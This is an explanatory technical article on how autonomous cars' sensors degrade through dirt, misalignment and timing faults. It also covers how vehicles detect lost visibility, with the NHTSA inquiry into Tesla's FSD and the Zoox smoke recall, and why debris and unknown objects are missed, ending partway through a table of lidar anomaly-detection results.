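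Dirt on a camera lens is too close to come into focus, so it appears as a blurred patch. A water droplet on the lens bends light and distorts whatever lies behind it. Mud on a lidar window blocks both the outgoing pulse and its reflection, leaving a blind patch in the same direction in every scan. Raindrops on the window cause missing points and weaker returns, and Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, found that the severity of these effects depends heavily on the window's surface material. Radar usually sits behind a plastic cover or bumper, which can also collect dirt. Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, note that moist dust is more likely than moisture alone to stay on a vertical surface.

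The most detailed public experiment comes from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which studied long-term sensor wear for NHTSA. For *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) searched repair shops and junkyards for worn parts but found too little variety, so they made substitutes, such as sandblasted acrylic sheets for pitted and scratched surfaces, and silicone sealant for tree sap. They mounted the sheets in front of sensors on the roof of a car, drove the car behind or past a second one, and used satellite positioning to measure the true distance between the two.

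At 13 metres, a clean lidar with 128 beams recorded 2,050 points on the second car, but only 62 behind the most heavily sandblasted sheet. A car with 62 points on it may still be easy to detect, but the number falls quickly with distance. Based on geometry alone, the 2,050 points would fall to about 35 at 100 metres, and the 62 to about one.

Smaller effects in the experiment are harder to interpret. The thickest sealant reduced another lidar's point count from 666 to 425 in one comparison and from 495 to 303 in another, at almost the same distance. The two clean readings differ by nearly as much as the sealant's apparent effect.

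The camera was most sensitive to shellac, a varnish that distorts light. It failed to detect the other car in nine trials with shellac, while most of the other treatments left its maximum detection range unchanged. In a later test of lane detection on a production car, the thickest shellac caused fewer errors than the thinner layers, probably because it contained fewer air bubbles. The amount of material on a lens can therefore be a poor guide to how well the camera works.

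These results probably understate the difficulty of detection in traffic. The test road held only one target, and the lidar analysis used satellite positions to identify which points belonged to it. However, Stowe and colleagues deliberately made some treatments more severe than the wear on the parts they had collected.

They also tested three production cars with driver assistance, driving each at 25 miles per hour towards a soft dummy car with the forward radar covered and the camera clear. In one car, six of the 14 treatments, including a dense layer of spruce needles, disabled both the collision warning and automatic emergency braking. In the other two cars, both functions worked every time. In a repeat test with steel-reinforced epoxy over the radar, the affected car took about 15 minutes to display a fault warning. A driver can therefore lose emergency braking before any warning appears,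 though three cars are too few to show which response is typical.

People also find it hard to judge how much dirt blocks a camera's view. WoodScape, a dataset from the car-parts maker Valeo, includes 5,000 public images in which people marked each area as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found plainly wrong labels in 685 images, ambiguous labels in another 519, and inconsistent use of "transparent" and "semi-transparent" in about 1,375. If those counts don't overlap, about half of the images had a labelling problem. The original split was also flawed because it put near-identical frames from the same scene in both the training and test sets.

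Beránek and colleagues divided the images again by scene and trained nine kinds of neural network to label every pixel. The best network labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, and a larger version of it labelled 94.5% correctly. An older method that graded small tiles had scored 87.4%, but on Valeo's much larger private dataset, so the two results are only loosely comparable. The new test images kept their original labels, so the score partly measures agreement with flawed human judgements. Annotators were least consistent in choosing between the two middle classes, which depends on how recognisable an object remains through the dirt.

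### An error of half a degree

Vibration, impacts and heat can turn a sensor slightly on its mounting. If it turns sideways by an angle *θ*, an object at distance *d* appears shifted sideways by about *d* tan *θ*. At 100 metres, a half-degree turn produces a shift of about 0.87 metres.

Suppose another car is driving in the middle of the next lane, 100 metres ahead. If the lanes are 3.7 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide, its near side is 0.9 metres from the lane line. The error makes the car appear almost to touch the line. At 200 metres the shift is 1.75 metres, so the car appears to be most of a metre inside the self-driving car's lane, and the self-driving car may brake unnecessarily. With the opposite error, a car ahead in the same lane may appear to be in the next one, and the self-driving car may not slow down for it.

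The same half degree shifts the apparent position of the box at 60 metres by 52 centimetres, more than the box's width. If the camera and lidar are misaligned by this much, the lidar points will fall beside the box in the camera image. If the lidar is tilted vertically instead, the points may appear to lie below the road. Software that assumes a fixed road height would then delete them as ground, but software that fits the road surface to the same tilted points could keep them.

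Trucks need even better alignment because they take longer to stop and so have to detect objects farther away. Researchers at the self-driving truck company Aurora calculate that an angular error of 5 milliradians (0.29 degrees) makes an object 450 metres away appear 2.25 metres from its true position (Xia, Fadadu and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*). They ignore sideways displacement of the sensor because moving it a few millimetres shifts an object's apparent position by only a few millimetres at any distance.

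Stowe and colleagues produced a larger error by moving a camera from one sedan to another of similar size. The slope of the windshield differed by a few degrees and the height of the camera by a few centimetres. When they drove past a parked car, the camera misplaced it by several metres, with the largest errors at long range. They made only one pass with each setup, but the errors match those expected from the change in geometry.

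Average detection scores can understate how serious misalignment is. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that combines cameras and lidar, and calls a drift of 0.5 degrees realistic for vehicles in use. With the cameras rotated by that amount, the detector kept 96.7% of the score it had with them aligned, or 98.1% with a module that learned to realign the data. But this test did not rotate the lidar. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) compared four detectors with either the lidar or the camera rotated, keeping the misalignment between the two the same. Accuracy fell mainly when the lidar was rotated, because these detectors rely on it for position. An average over all objects can also stay high when the few distant ones are placed in the wrong lane.

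Checking whether the sensors agree with each other doesn't catch every misalignment. If a roof rack shifts with the camera and lidar both attached, they can still agree while pointing the wrong way. Tahiraj and colleagues also warn that many automatic correction methods always adjust the lidar data to match the camera, which spoils good lidar data if the camera is the one that has moved. They propose using the apparent motion of stationary objects to tell whether the lidar itself has turned. For example, when a car drives straight towards a pole, a misaligned lidar records the pole drifting sideways.

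### Late and frozen data

A timing fault can make an object appear in the wrong place even when every sensor is clean and correctly aimed. At a freeway speed of 30 metres per second, a lidar scan that is 0.1 seconds old shows a stationary box ahead three metres farther away than it now is. Software can correct for the delay if it knows when the sensor took the reading, but the correction will be wrong if the timestamp is wrong or two sensors' clocks are not synchronized. A car crossing the road at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in 0.1 seconds, so its camera image and lidar points may not match if they were captured that far apart.

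The toolkit's faults include delays of one, two, four or eight frames. For a camera or lidar running at ten frames a second, these delays last 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The radar in its example dataset scans four times a second, so its delays last 0.25 to 2 seconds. With a two-second delay at freeway speed, the car would reach the box while the radar data still showed the box 60 metres ahead.

Some software faults repeat old data. A camera driver may crash and leave the last good image in place. Because that image looks normal, checks on timestamps and frame order are better suited to this fault than checks on image quality. Other faults remove data selectively. A misconfigured filter might discard all lidar returns between two distances, leaving a gap that looks like empty road.

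### Several faults at once

Faults can make each other worse. A crack in a lens lets in moisture, which condenses only on some days, so the image may be clear when a mechanic inspects it. A lidar with an unsteady scanner produces blind spots that move around in fog and resemble ordinary changes in the scene. A small shift in a radar's beam direction can change which walls and guardrails produce ghost targets.

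Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations by pairing the single faults in their list, so the combinations are plausible mechanisms but don't show what happens most often on the road. Combined faults do occur. One of the worn parts that Stowe and colleagues collected was a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it.

### Keeping sensors clear

Wipers and washers remove dirt, air jets blow away droplets, and heaters melt ice and clear condensation. Water-repellent coatings reduce the number of droplets that form on the sensor's surface, but *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes water-repellent sprays as temporary. It also discusses an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes droplets off a lens. Each unit serves one camera and needs its own power supply and control boards. An evaluation kit costs more than 100 euros, though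 mass production might lower the price.

A washer can leave foam and water behind. *Contaminations on lidar sensor covers* tested how both affect lidar data, along with dew, dirt, artificial dirt and oil. Cleaning cannot repair a scratched window or straighten a bent bracket.

Waymo's own statements describe how it keeps the sensors on its driverless taxis clean. Waymo (2020) listed wipers and nozzles among the cleaning tools for its fifth-generation system. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) describes automated cleaning with heating elements for the sixth generation, which the company says keeps the sensors clear without the vehicle having to pull over. According to Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’*, the company can also fit more demanding cleaning equipment in colder cities. Neither Waymo's 2025 post nor its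 2026 description of the system gives figures for how often dirt blocks a sensor or how long cleaning takes, so outsiders can't judge how well the equipment works in heavy slush.

Overlapping fields of view provide a backup when cleaning fails. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views all around the vehicle. Engadget reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. With fewer cameras covering the same surroundings, each blocked lens generally matters more. Waymo says, however, that its new cameras have higher resolution and that lidar and radar provide backup when a camera's view is limited. Lidar and radar can help locate a pedestrian or a parked car, but they can't show whether a traffic light is red, so that task requires another clean camera facing the same direction.

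### What the fault toolkit reproduces

The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 94 software routines that add faults to recorded data, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults are grouped by origin as environmental (34), hardware (26), software (16), calibration (nine) and combined (nine). Faults that vary in strength have four levels, from mild to extreme, and some can worsen gradually to imitate an ageing laser or amplifier. The toolkit labels each altered frame with the fault and its severity, so researchers can check whether diagnostic software identifies the fault correctly.

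The routines imitate the symptoms of a fault without simulating its physical cause. For example, the one for a dirty lidar window removes or weakens points in a patch, but it doesn't calculate how light passes through a layer of mud. The severity levels aren't based on measured damage, so "severe" contamination doesn't represent a known amount of dirt. The toolkit also processes each sensor's data separately, so to imitate a splash that hits a camera and a lidar together, a researcher would have to add matching faults to both recordings.

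*From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (2026), a systematic review of sensor systems, recommends that any claim of robustness specify whether researchers exposed the actual sensor or added the corruption digitally. Stowe and colleagues put real materials in front of real sensors but covered a small set of conditions. The toolkit covers many more, but its published demonstration shows only one frame per sensor, and for some faults its developers chose the random pattern that made the effect most visible. The developers recommend treating the toolkit's results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to each fault, and testing any diagnostic software trained with it on data from real degraded sensors.

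## How a vehicle detects that it can no longer see well enough

Fog or mud on a lens can leave a car unable to see well enough for its speed. Degradation detection software checks for this by estimating how well the sensors are working and comparing the estimate with what the car needs at its current speed. If the view is too poor, the software slows or stops the car, warns a driver or hands over control.

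### Estimating what the sensors can see

Software can check the sensor itself by confirming that images arrive on time, that a lidar's laser has enough power and that no patch of a lens stays blurred from frame to frame. A camera in fog may still pass such checks, so the software also has to assess visibility in the scene.

One way a vehicle can detect poor visibility is to check whether it still sees things that should be visible. If a camera normally picks out lane markings 80 metres ahead on a straight road but now loses them at 40, its view has probably shrunk. With lidar, the software can count the points that come back from the ground. That count fell in both fog and rain in the indoor tests by Sezgin and colleagues, so a moderate drop could mean either poor visibility or a wet road.

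Developers can also train a neural network on images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. The network gives each new image a score, and the car responds when the score crosses a threshold. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) seems to work roughly like this. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, the company has used software called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asked for the training data and classification threshold of each, but Tesla hasn't published them.

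Measuring current visibility works best in fog that thickens slowly. A dust cloud or smoke plume has an edge, so a car at freeway speed can go from clear air to almost no visibility within a second. To respond in time, the software has to recognise the cloud or plume before the car enters it, while most of the image still looks sharp.

### How much time a warning needs

To stop for an obstacle, a car must detect it from at least this distance:

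*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car braking hard on dry asphalt, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in 64 metres. If an attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, the car travels 45 metres before braking begins, for a total of 109 metres.

The car travels 30 metres for each second the warning is late. Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane and the driver, who can't see it yet, needs the warning 109 metres away to stop in time. If the warning comes half a second late, the car hits the truck at about 14 metres per second. If it comes one second late, the impact speed is 20 metres per second, and at two seconds it is 29, hardly slower than with no braking. Even a short delay leads to a fast impact because a braking car loses most of its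 speed in the last part of the stop.

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has stopped paying attention. A driver who takes four seconds to look up, understand the warning and brake would need it 184 metres ahead.

The same formula gives the highest safe speed for a given view. In the earlier fog example, with 100-metre visibility, lidar could detect a dark coat 30 metres away and a white van 49 metres away. If an automated car brakes after half a second, it can stop in time for the coat at up to about 17 metres per second and for the van at up to about 23. Visibility alone therefore doesn't determine a safe speed. The developer also has to decide which object the car must be able to stop for, and a pedestrian in dark clothes requires a much lower speed than a white van.

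A planner that needs to know what an object is before braking for it can't brake until the software classifies the object, which may happen at a much shorter distance than detection. NHTSA asked Tesla for the detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility once fog or glare comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long the driver then has before the system switches off. Those intervals would show how much of the 109 metres is left for the driver, but none of them is public.

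### Why the detector can fail together with perception

A vehicle's check for degraded vision is least reliable when it uses the same images as the object detector. If a grey car is in fog of almost the same grey, the detector finds no edges and reports nothing. Its confidence scores don't reveal the miss, because it only scores objects it has found. A network that checks for degraded images may rate the image as clear, because it looks much like an empty road on an overcast day, which is common in training data.

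Training data can add to the problem. If a company's recordings contain few examples of low sun through dust, both networks will perform poorly in those conditions. Human labelers also can't mark a car they can't see in a washed-out frame. Developers can correct some of these labels using later frames. If a stopped car becomes visible at 30 metres, it must have been there when the camera was 80 metres away, so the earlier frame should be labelled as degraded.

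The more the warning software's failures overlap with the object detector's, the less protection it adds. Suppose the object detector misses a stopped car in one foggy encounter in 100, and the warning software also fails in one in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur once in 10,000 encounters. If the warning software fails in half of the cases where the object detector does, both occur once in 200. Separate tests of the two networks would give the same scores in either case, so a developer has to test them together.

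A second source of information can reduce the overlap. For example, a radar may still track the car ahead after the camera loses it, or a stored map may show that a road sign should be in view.

### False alarms and quieter warnings

Setting the threshold for a visibility warning involves the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms as setting the threshold for detecting an object. Suppose visibility becomes dangerously poor on one drive in 500, and the software catches 95% of those cases but gives a false warning on 2% of the other drives. In 500 drives, it will give about ten false warnings and one real one. Drivers may reasonably learn to ignore the warnings. In a driverless car, each false warning could mean a needless slowdown or stop.

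The developer therefore has a reason to make the system less sensitive, or its warnings less intrusive, and either change can hide a real hazard. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and to describe how missed detections changed. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching the road in fog could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA asked for any studies Tesla has showing that drivers respond just as well to the new alert.

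### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

NHTSA's questions come from the most detailed public inquiry into how vehicles detect degraded visibility on real roads. It began on 17 October 2024 with preliminary evaluation PE24031, which covered about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused a reported injury.

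NHTSA first asked broadly whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the suspected defect to the degradation detection system, and the number of crashes had risen to nine, one of them fatal. The same day, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars have a defect, but KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes it as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

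NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

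This is the pattern you would expect when a vehicle's perception fails and the vehicle doesn't detect that it can no longer see well enough. Crash reports can't show how often this happens, because they exclude near misses.

Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla later judged that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, a weak result even by the company's own assessment. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it had concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

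The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency listed six more recent incidents to analyse. It has since asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a crash rate for fog or glare.

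#### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 concerns "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that FSD uses the raw amount of light reaching each pixel, before the usual processing into a picture. This could preserve detail that processing discards, but it couldn't recover detail from a saturated pixel or light that dust had blocked on the way to the lens. NHTSA asked Tesla for test results, a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature, and its view on whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

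NHTSA has also asked for the tests, reports and messages behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents aren't public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario. The title therefore doesn't show that Tesla regarded dropping radar as a mistake.

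NHTSA also listed 15 public descriptions of FSD by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. The agency asked whether each matches what the system can do and whether it implies more automation than the car has.

#### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to a January 2026 news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group. This argument has some merit in fog, because a driver can see the fog through the windshield, but the driver can't see whether the cameras are still detecting the car ahead. Glare may also affect a camera when a driver using a sun visor can see well enough. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions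 had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla also defends FSD with crash statistics. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures average over all weather, so a system could achieve them and still warn too late in fog.

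Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives the company until 23 September to complete eight of them, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". By early December 2026, none of Tesla's answers had become public, nor had any recall or decision to close the investigation.

Tesla may well have answered in private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier response, so there is no public version. Outsiders can read the regulator's suspicions in some detail but almost none of the evidence that might confirm or dispel them. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page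 were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### The Zoox taxi in the smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi in Las Vegas came upon a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that no cones marked the scene. The taxi drove into the smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote Zoox employee. Nobody was hurt. First responders later placed cones across two of the three lanes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

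Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles, which Quartz (2026) describes as its entire fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), software in use since 23 April may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at emergency scenes. The remedy was a software update that Zoox says enhances an ability the cars already had, so the developers had anticipated smoke before the car drove into it.

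The public reports don't explain why. Software that ignores smoke, so that the car doesn't brake for every exhaust plume, may also treat the space behind the smoke as empty, but it isn't known whether Zoox's software did this. It is safer to mark that space as unknown and limit the car's speed so that it can stop before reaching it.

Zoox called the incident the only event of its kind, but its 105 taxis may have encountered very few smoke-covered fire scenes in the two months since the software's release. One failure in two such encounters would be much more alarming than one in 200, and Zoox has not given the number of encounters.

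In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases". His point about edge cases is persuasive for a taxi fleet, since a company with hundreds of cars in a city should expect to encounter fire scenes regularly, even if a single driver may go years without seeing one.

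### Handing over and stopping safely

When a car detects that its view is too poor, its options depend on who else can drive. Driver-assistance systems usually hand control to the driver, who may already be watching the road. This works badly if the driver has come to trust the system and stopped watching, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) calls automation complacency. It doesn't work at all if the driver is asleep, however early the warning comes. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that they had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on.

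The car can make a handover safer by slowing down as soon as it gives the alert. At 20 metres per second, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs 59 metres to stop, compared with 109 metres at 30 metres per second. If the system switches off at full speed, the driver has to understand the situation and deal with it in the same few seconds.

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it must reach a safe stop by itself. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In light fog the car may only need to slow down. If the view gets worse, it can leave at the next exit, pull onto the shoulder or, as a last resort, stop in its lane. It still has to see the shoulder to pull over safely, since someone may be standing there. If the car waits too long to respond, it may no longer see well enough to choose a place and may have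 to stop in its lane.

Stopping in a freeway lane can be as dangerous as driving on. Suppose visibility is 50 metres and another driver approaches the stopped car from behind at 30 metres per second. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, they have 5 metres left for braking and hit the car at almost full speed.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping in a live lane, although neither is known to have involved poor visibility or a deliberate safe stop. A Tesla Model 3 had stopped on Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* that troopers couldn't say why it had stopped. Later that month, a pickup hit another stopped Model 3 in Mesa, Arizona, also killing the Tesla's driver. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques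 fatales* (2026) reports that Tesla recorded both cars at a speed of zero with driver assistance engaged. Phantom braking is one possible explanation, but the drivers may also have fallen ill or asleep.

On city streets, a stopped driverless car is more likely to obstruct traffic than to cause a high-speed collision. But NHTSA has documented driverless cars blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters, so stopping wherever the view gets poor is not a safe rule near an emergency.

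Remote staff can help a stopped car move again. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated these operations, found that companies' policies and qualifications for these staff vary widely. The staff also see the scene mainly through the car's own sensors, so smoke that obscures the sensors may leave them with little information. Reversing was a sensible choice in Las Vegas because the taxi had just driven over that stretch of road, but a car that reverses on a foggy freeway could meet traffic coming from behind.

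## Why vehicles miss debris, chains, gates and standing water

An autonomous car with clean, working sensors in clear air can still drive into a plank, a chain or a flooded underpass. Human drivers also find debris hard to avoid. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures linking road debris to more than 50,000 US crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, when almost every car had a human driver.

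### Small objects at stopping distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, starts braking half a second after it detects an obstacle, and slows at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so it has to detect the obstacle from 90 metres away. At that distance, an object 30 centimetres high spans an angle of about 0.0033 radians (its height divided by its distance), or 0.19 degrees. A lidar whose scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart puts about two lines on it.

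The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, a wet road and a lower object. The wet-road results use an assumed deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, half the dry-road value.

| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Lidar lines on a 30 cm object | Lidar lines on a 10 cm object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, dry | 26 m | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 15 m/s, wet | 45 m | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 30 m/s, dry | 90 m | 1.9 | 0.6 |
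| 30 m/s, wet | 165 m | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 35 m/s, dry | 120 m | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A value below one is roughly the chance that at least one line hits the object in a single scan. About two scans in three would therefore miss a 10-centimetre plank on a wet freeway at the distance where the car needs to start braking.

More scan lines fall on the object as the car approaches, but waiting for them uses up stopping distance. If the software on a dry freeway waits half a second, or five more scans, before trusting a faint detection at 90 metres, the car hits the object at about 13 metres per second. Swerving takes less room than stopping, but the next lane must be free. Moving two metres sideways at an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, including the half-second delay.

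Training data also becomes scarce at about this distance. *TruckDrive* (2026), which presents a dataset for self-driving trucks, reports that the number of labelled objects in earlier urban datasets drops sharply beyond 80 metres. A network that uses those datasets is trained on few examples of anything at freeway stopping distance, let alone of a muffler or a ladder. The TruckDrive dataset has about 165,000 labelled frames and lidar data that extends to 400 metres, so it should help networks detect distant objects, though not necessarily unusual ones.

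### Low objects and stationary radar returns

Lidar software often removes the road surface before it looks for objects, as Autoware does, and it can remove low objects along with the road. If the software's estimate of the road's slope is off by 0.1 degrees, its estimate of the road's height 90 metres away is off by 16 centimetres, which is enough to remove a 10-centimetre plank. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. A more cautious setting would keep the plank, but also bumps and patches of rough asphalt.

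Radar is a limited backup for detecting a steel beam. The beam reflects radio waves strongly but, as with the cardboard box in the first section, velocity readings hardly separate a stationary beam from the road, signs and bridges around it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a beam straight ahead at 30.0 metres per second and a signpost five degrees to the side at 29.9.

Height would help distinguish objects on the road from those above it, but many car radars measure it poorly. If a radar can only resolve elevation to within five degrees, each measurement at 90 metres covers about 8 metres vertically, enough to include both the road and an overhead sign. A car that braked for every such return would brake at many bridges. Designers can avoid this by giving stationary returns little weight unless a camera confirms them or the radar previously detected the object moving.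 The system can then keep tracking a car that stops in traffic, but it gives little weight to a ladder that was already lying on the road unless a camera confirms it.

### Objects outside the list of classes

A network trained on a fixed list of classes has trouble with a chair in the road even when it lies close by and in plain view. Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel or lidar point, have to choose something. They usually compute a raw score *z* for each class and convert the scores to probabilities:

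*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

The probabilities for the known classes always add up to one. If the raw scores for "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "road" are 2, 0 and 0, the network gives "vehicle" a probability of 79%. Raw scores of 12, 10 and 10 produce the same 79%, although the evidence for a vehicle may be much stronger. The conversion therefore discards the information that none of the known classes fits well.

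Nekrasov and colleagues show a network confidently labelling a chair on the road as "other vehicle". That mistake may do little harm, because a car will normally stop for a stationary vehicle. Labelling a plank as road is much more dangerous. Detecting an object doesn't guarantee a safe response either. In an earlier Waymo collision, the car hit a pole after its software had given the pole too low a damage score.

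Anomaly segmentation tries to find the parts of an image that don't fit the known classes well. The simplest method, Max Logit, uses the highest raw class score before conversion to probabilities, so it distinguishes a top score of 2 from one of 12. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey, distinguishes anomalies, which are absent from the training data, from obstacles, which are present in it. A traffic cone lying in the lane may be an obstacle without being an anomaly, so a car needs more than a good anomaly detector to avoid debris.

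### From *Lost and Found* to current anomaly detectors

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted to small hazards and lost cargo. The team, mostly at the carmaker Daimler, recorded 37 kinds of obstacle with a pair of cameras and labelled 2,104 frames. For each small patch of the image, their method tested whether a roughly horizontal or roughly upright surface better explained the difference between the two camera views, without trying to recognise the objects.

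It could detect obstacles 5 centimetres high at 20 metres, which is enough distance for the car in the earlier example to stop from about 13 metres per second. Such an object is about six pixels tall in these cameras' images. An object 30 centimetres high at 90 metres is about eight pixels tall, but its distance is much harder to measure. An error of a quarter of a pixel in matching the two views changes the estimated distance by about 20 centimetres at 20 metres and by about 4 metres at 90 metres.

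Across the test set, the method covered about 40% of an obstacle's pixels on average while producing three false detections per frame. These were narrow upright strips, which later processing could partly remove. In one scene, all the methods tested missed a square piece of timber because it lay so low. Pinggera and colleagues also excluded objects lower than 5 centimetres from the results as harmless, which is reasonable for flat wood but less so for a board with nails in it.

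*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced a common test with separate tracks for anomalies anywhere in the scene and obstacles on the road. By default, its evaluation discards detected patches smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track. A 30-centimetre cube at 90 metres would cover about 59 pixels in the *Lost and Found* cameras, just above the obstacle track's minimum. The default method also uses the labelled images to choose the detection threshold that best balances precision and recall, but a car on the road has no labels and must use a threshold chosen in advance.

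Recent methods do much better on this benchmark. *OoDDINO* (2025) first detects unusual objects, then selects the unusual pixels within them. Its main measure of false alarms is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. Adding OoDDINO to an existing method, RPL, cut that share from 11.7% to 7.8% on the anomaly track and from 0.6% to 0.06% on the obstacle track.

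The obstacle result is a tenfold improvement, but 0.06% of a million normal pixels is still 600 pixels, about ten times the area of the distant cube. Those pixels might form several false objects or be scattered specks that a filter could remove, so the score can't be converted into false alarms per mile. At 20 images a second, even one false object in every 10,000 images would mean about seven an hour. The 95% figure is an average over pixels, so large nearby objects count for more than small distant ones.

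*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that the common benchmarks for anomaly segmentation lack varied weather and complicated scenes, and proposes one that includes them. A detector that does well on dry streets may flag snowbanks or reflections on a wet road as anomalies.

#### Lidar results

Anomaly detection from lidar alone is far less advanced. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with a 128-beam lidar. In 68 of them, they placed objects that did not appear in the training data, such as a computer monitor and a surfboard, on quiet roads. In the other two, they came across debris while driving, including a bucket on a highway. They adapted five detection methods, most of them from image research.

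Nekrasov and colleagues published the share of real objects each method found and a combined score that also penalises false detections. The number of false detections in the table is calculated from those two figures.

| Method | What it treats as a sign of an anomaly | Real objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | Disagreement among three networks | 17% | about 200 |
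| Void Classifier | Resemblance to unlabelled training data | 18% | about 310 |
| RbA | No known class claims the points | 24% | about 1,400 |
| Max Logit | Low raw scores for every class | 26% | about 2,300 |
| MC Dropout | Disagreement among 50 varied runs of one network | 2% | about 130 |

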